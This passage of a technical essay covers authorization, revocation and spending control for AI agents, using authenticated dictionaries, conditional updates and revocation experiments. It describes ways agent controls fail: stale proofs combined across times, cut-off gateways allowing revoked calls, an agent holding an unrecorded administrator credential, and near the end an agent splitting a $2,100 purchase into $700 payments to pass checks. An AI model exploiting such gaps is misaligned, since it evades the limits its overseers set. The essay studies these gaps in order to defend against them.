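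When a chain of authority crosses company boundaries, a proof can also combine records from different times and show a chain that never existed. Suppose the shipping agent authorises a courier agent, and the delivery firm records this in its own dictionary. The ordering agent withdraws the shipping agent's authority at 12:02, and the firm adds the courier's row at 12:04. A proof that combines the company's root from 12:00 with the firm's root from 12:05 shows a complete chain, although the first link was withdrawn before the second was recorded. Clients can limit the damage by accepting only recent checkpoints from both companies, but the error can still occur.

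*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) summarises heartbeat-bound credentials, which limit how long derived authority lasts. An agent's credential works only as long as the agent above it regularly proves that it is still active. If the manager shuts down the procurement agent, any authority derived from that agent expires within a bounded time, even if nobody knows which agents received it.

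### Why current permissions are not enough

A log-derived map could let clients check an agent's authority with one lookup instead of following chains of delegations. After each log entry, the map's rule could set the row of every agent that has lost its authority to "none". But the operator would still need to keep the individual delegations.

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) shows that two histories can lead to the same current permissions yet require opposite decisions after the same revocation. Suppose that in two companies the manager authorises the procurement agent, which authorises the ordering agent. In the first company, the manager has also authorised the ordering agent directly. Both companies have the same table of current permissions, and would even have the same list of who can pass authority to whom, directly or indirectly. If the procurement agent now withdraws its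 delegation, the ordering agent keeps its authority in the first company but loses it in the second.

Choi and colleagues prove that exponentially many such cases can share the same list of who can reach whom. They tested whether four open-weight language models could make these decisions. Each test was a pair of histories with opposite correct answers, and a model had to get both right. Given short extracts from the histories, the models solved between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs. When they also received a trusted "allow" or "deny" for the current question, they solved 15 or 16.

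The test had only sixteen pairs, and a model that always gave the same answer would get half the individual questions right but score zero on pairs. The extracts were only 256 tokens long and may have left out events the models needed. Still, the result is a reason to give an agent an answer computed from a map instead of a log extract to interpret.

### One budget pledged to two suppliers

Pledges raise a difficulty that permissions usually don't, because two outsiders compete for the same thing. Suppose the procurement agent has a $10,000 project budget, and two suppliers each want all of it set aside before they start work. As before, the operator publishes a checkpoint two minutes after each five-minute cutoff. At 12:03, both suppliers look up "project-budget/pledge" under the checkpoint stamped 12:00, and both receive an absence proof. The agent then signs a pledge to each.

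Both proofs are valid, and both are true, since nobody had pledged the budget at 12:00. The suppliers also see the same state, as value binding guarantees. A newer absence proof wouldn't help, because the agent could sign another pledge a second later. A supplier should therefore not start work until she has proof that the budget is pledged to her.

A conditional update ensures that only one of them can get this proof. Each request names the old content of the row as well as the new content, such as "change this row from empty to pledged to supplier A". The server applies the requests one at a time:

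| Time | Event | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Both look up the budget | Proof that it is free | Proof that it is free |
| 12:04 | A's request arrives, then B's | Accepted | Refused, because the row is no longer empty |
| 12:07 | The operator publishes the checkpoint stamped 12:05 | Proof of the pledge to A | Proof of the pledge to A |

In a sparse Merkle tree, the auditor's usual check of an update also covers this condition, because the check starts from the row's old content. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) defines an update this way, with a key, an old leaf and a new leaf, and includes a computer-checked proof about the circuits that verify such operations.

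The condition alone doesn't protect supplier A for long, because the server could apply a second update that correctly names A's pledge as the old content and replaces it with a pledge to B. The dictionary's rule must also require A's signature to remove or reduce her pledge. Since the company signs to create a pledge and the supplier signs to release it, neither side can change it alone.

Supplier A doesn't have to wait until 12:07 if the company uses a log-derived map and its log publishes checkpoints more often than the map. Suppose the map checkpoint stamped 12:00 covers the first 920 log entries, and A's pledge is entry 940. The map proves the budget was free after those entries. A reads entries 920 to 939, and if none of them pledges the budget, hers is the first pledge. The rule that builds the next map must give the budget to the first valid pledge in the log and ignore later ones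 until A releases hers.

If suppliers want only part of the budget, the row must record the total pledged so far. Suppose A asks for 6,000 dollars and B for 5,000. After A's request succeeds, B's request fails because the total has changed since she read it. She can try again with the new total, but only 4,000 dollars remain.

This works only if the key identifies the budget. If the company used "procurement-agent/supplier-A" and "procurement-agent/supplier-B" as keys, each pledge would have its own empty row and both conditional updates would succeed. The same would happen if an agent could register one budget under two names. Zhu and Wang guard against a similar trick with permissions by counting together all grants from the same issuer to the same controlling party under the same policy. An agent that may create only one helper agent therefore can't create a second under a new grant number.

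For ordinary payments, which need live state, Blackburn and colleagues' system reserves the money in a single step and then issues a single-use credential. The credential contains a hash of the payer, payee, amount and other details, so nobody can use it for a different payment. This prevents double spending within that system, but it doesn't let a third party confirm that the same money isn't reserved elsewhere. The public table has a similar limit, because a conditional update can only detect conflicts with pledges recorded there.

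### Recorded permissions and real access

A lookup shows which permission the company has recorded, but the programs that control an agent's tools may not be following that record. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this on a network of 16 cloud machines. Two receivers passed revocations to eight gateways, which decided whether to allow an agent's tool calls. Both receivers acknowledged and stored a revocation, but a deliberate network fault cut one of them off from its four gateways. Those gateways received 112 of the 225 calls and allowed them all, and each of those calls changed a file or a database.

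The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. The proportion follows from how the researchers divided the calls among the gateways, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. In another test, an agent chose its own calls. When a revocation reached the gateways, all 31 of the agent's later calls failed. When the receiver stored the revocation without passing it on, 344 calls went through and caused 145 changes.

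Liu and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell from the receiver's records alone whether the gateways have enforced a revocation. They count a revocation as complete only when every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed it and separate checks of the files and databases find no forbidden changes during a stated period.

The experiment did not use an authenticated dictionary, and a revocation in a map is no more effective than one in a receiver's database if the gateways never receive it. But a gateway that required a recent proof for each call would fail more safely. If it were cut off, it would refuse all calls once the acceptance window had passed, including those from agents with valid permissions.

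Even when every gateway refuses new calls, calls accepted earlier may still take effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes a procedure to establish that an authorisation can have no further effects. A ledger first retires the authorisation, so that nobody can derive new authority from it. Each provider then sets a local barrier, refuses every later action under that authorisation, and accounts for everything it had already accepted. Each message between providers must also have exactly one recorded outcome, because a message can be in transit while both providers' queues are empty. If any evidence is missing, the verdict is "indeterminate", however long the verifier waits.

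The tests involved no outside providers and matched all 17 expected outcomes. Retiring the authorisation in the ledger did not by itself stop an action already scheduled, but the action failed where a provider's barrier was in place. The procedure uses a ledger and signed certificates rather than an authenticated dictionary. A dictionary could record that the manager has retired the authorisation, but the providers would still have to set their own barriers.

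An agent can also gain access that no row records. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The payment and delivery go through correctly, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. A lookup of the agent's spending permission would return the correct value but wouldn't show this credential, and a refund wouldn't remove it.

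In Zhu and Wang's design, a broker first quarantines everything the agent acquires. It then reads each resource's real capabilities from the provider's data and activates the resource only if they fit the agent's permissions. The agent never receives the credential, only a handle that works through the broker. In one test, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another, which used real container software, none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised start. Both tests used Zhu and Wang's own cases, so the results show that the software follows the design, but not that the design covers every way to acquire access. The design stores its records in an ordinary transactional database, not an authenticated dictionary. A company that uses both the broker and an authenticated dictionary should write a new permission to the dictionary only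 after the broker has examined the resource, so that the row describes what the provider delivered, which may differ from what the agent ordered.

The company can look for unrecorded access by comparing its table with the accounts and permissions that providers report. The Agent Name Service's monitor does this for identities. It compares an agent's live internet records with those in the log and publishes any differences, but it cannot revoke anything. A similar check for permissions would find a forgotten cloud account only if the company knew to ask that provider, and it would miss a password that somebody pasted into the agent's instructions.

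A cryptographic record does not guarantee that its contents are true. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (Santos, 2026) describes a system that records coding assistants' changes on a blockchain. The record can show that a state existed by a certain time, the order of the states, and which key committed them, but not that a recorded prompt is genuine, because the operator can invent one before committing it. Similarly, a row can list an agent's limit as 800 dollars while the bank's own system allows 5,000.

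Even when the recorded limit and the real one agree, the agent may not do what the manager intended. It can split a 2,100-dollar purchase into three payments of 700 dollars that each pass the payment service's check. It can also spend 800 dollars on something nobody needs. To catch either problem, the finance department has to review what the agent bought.
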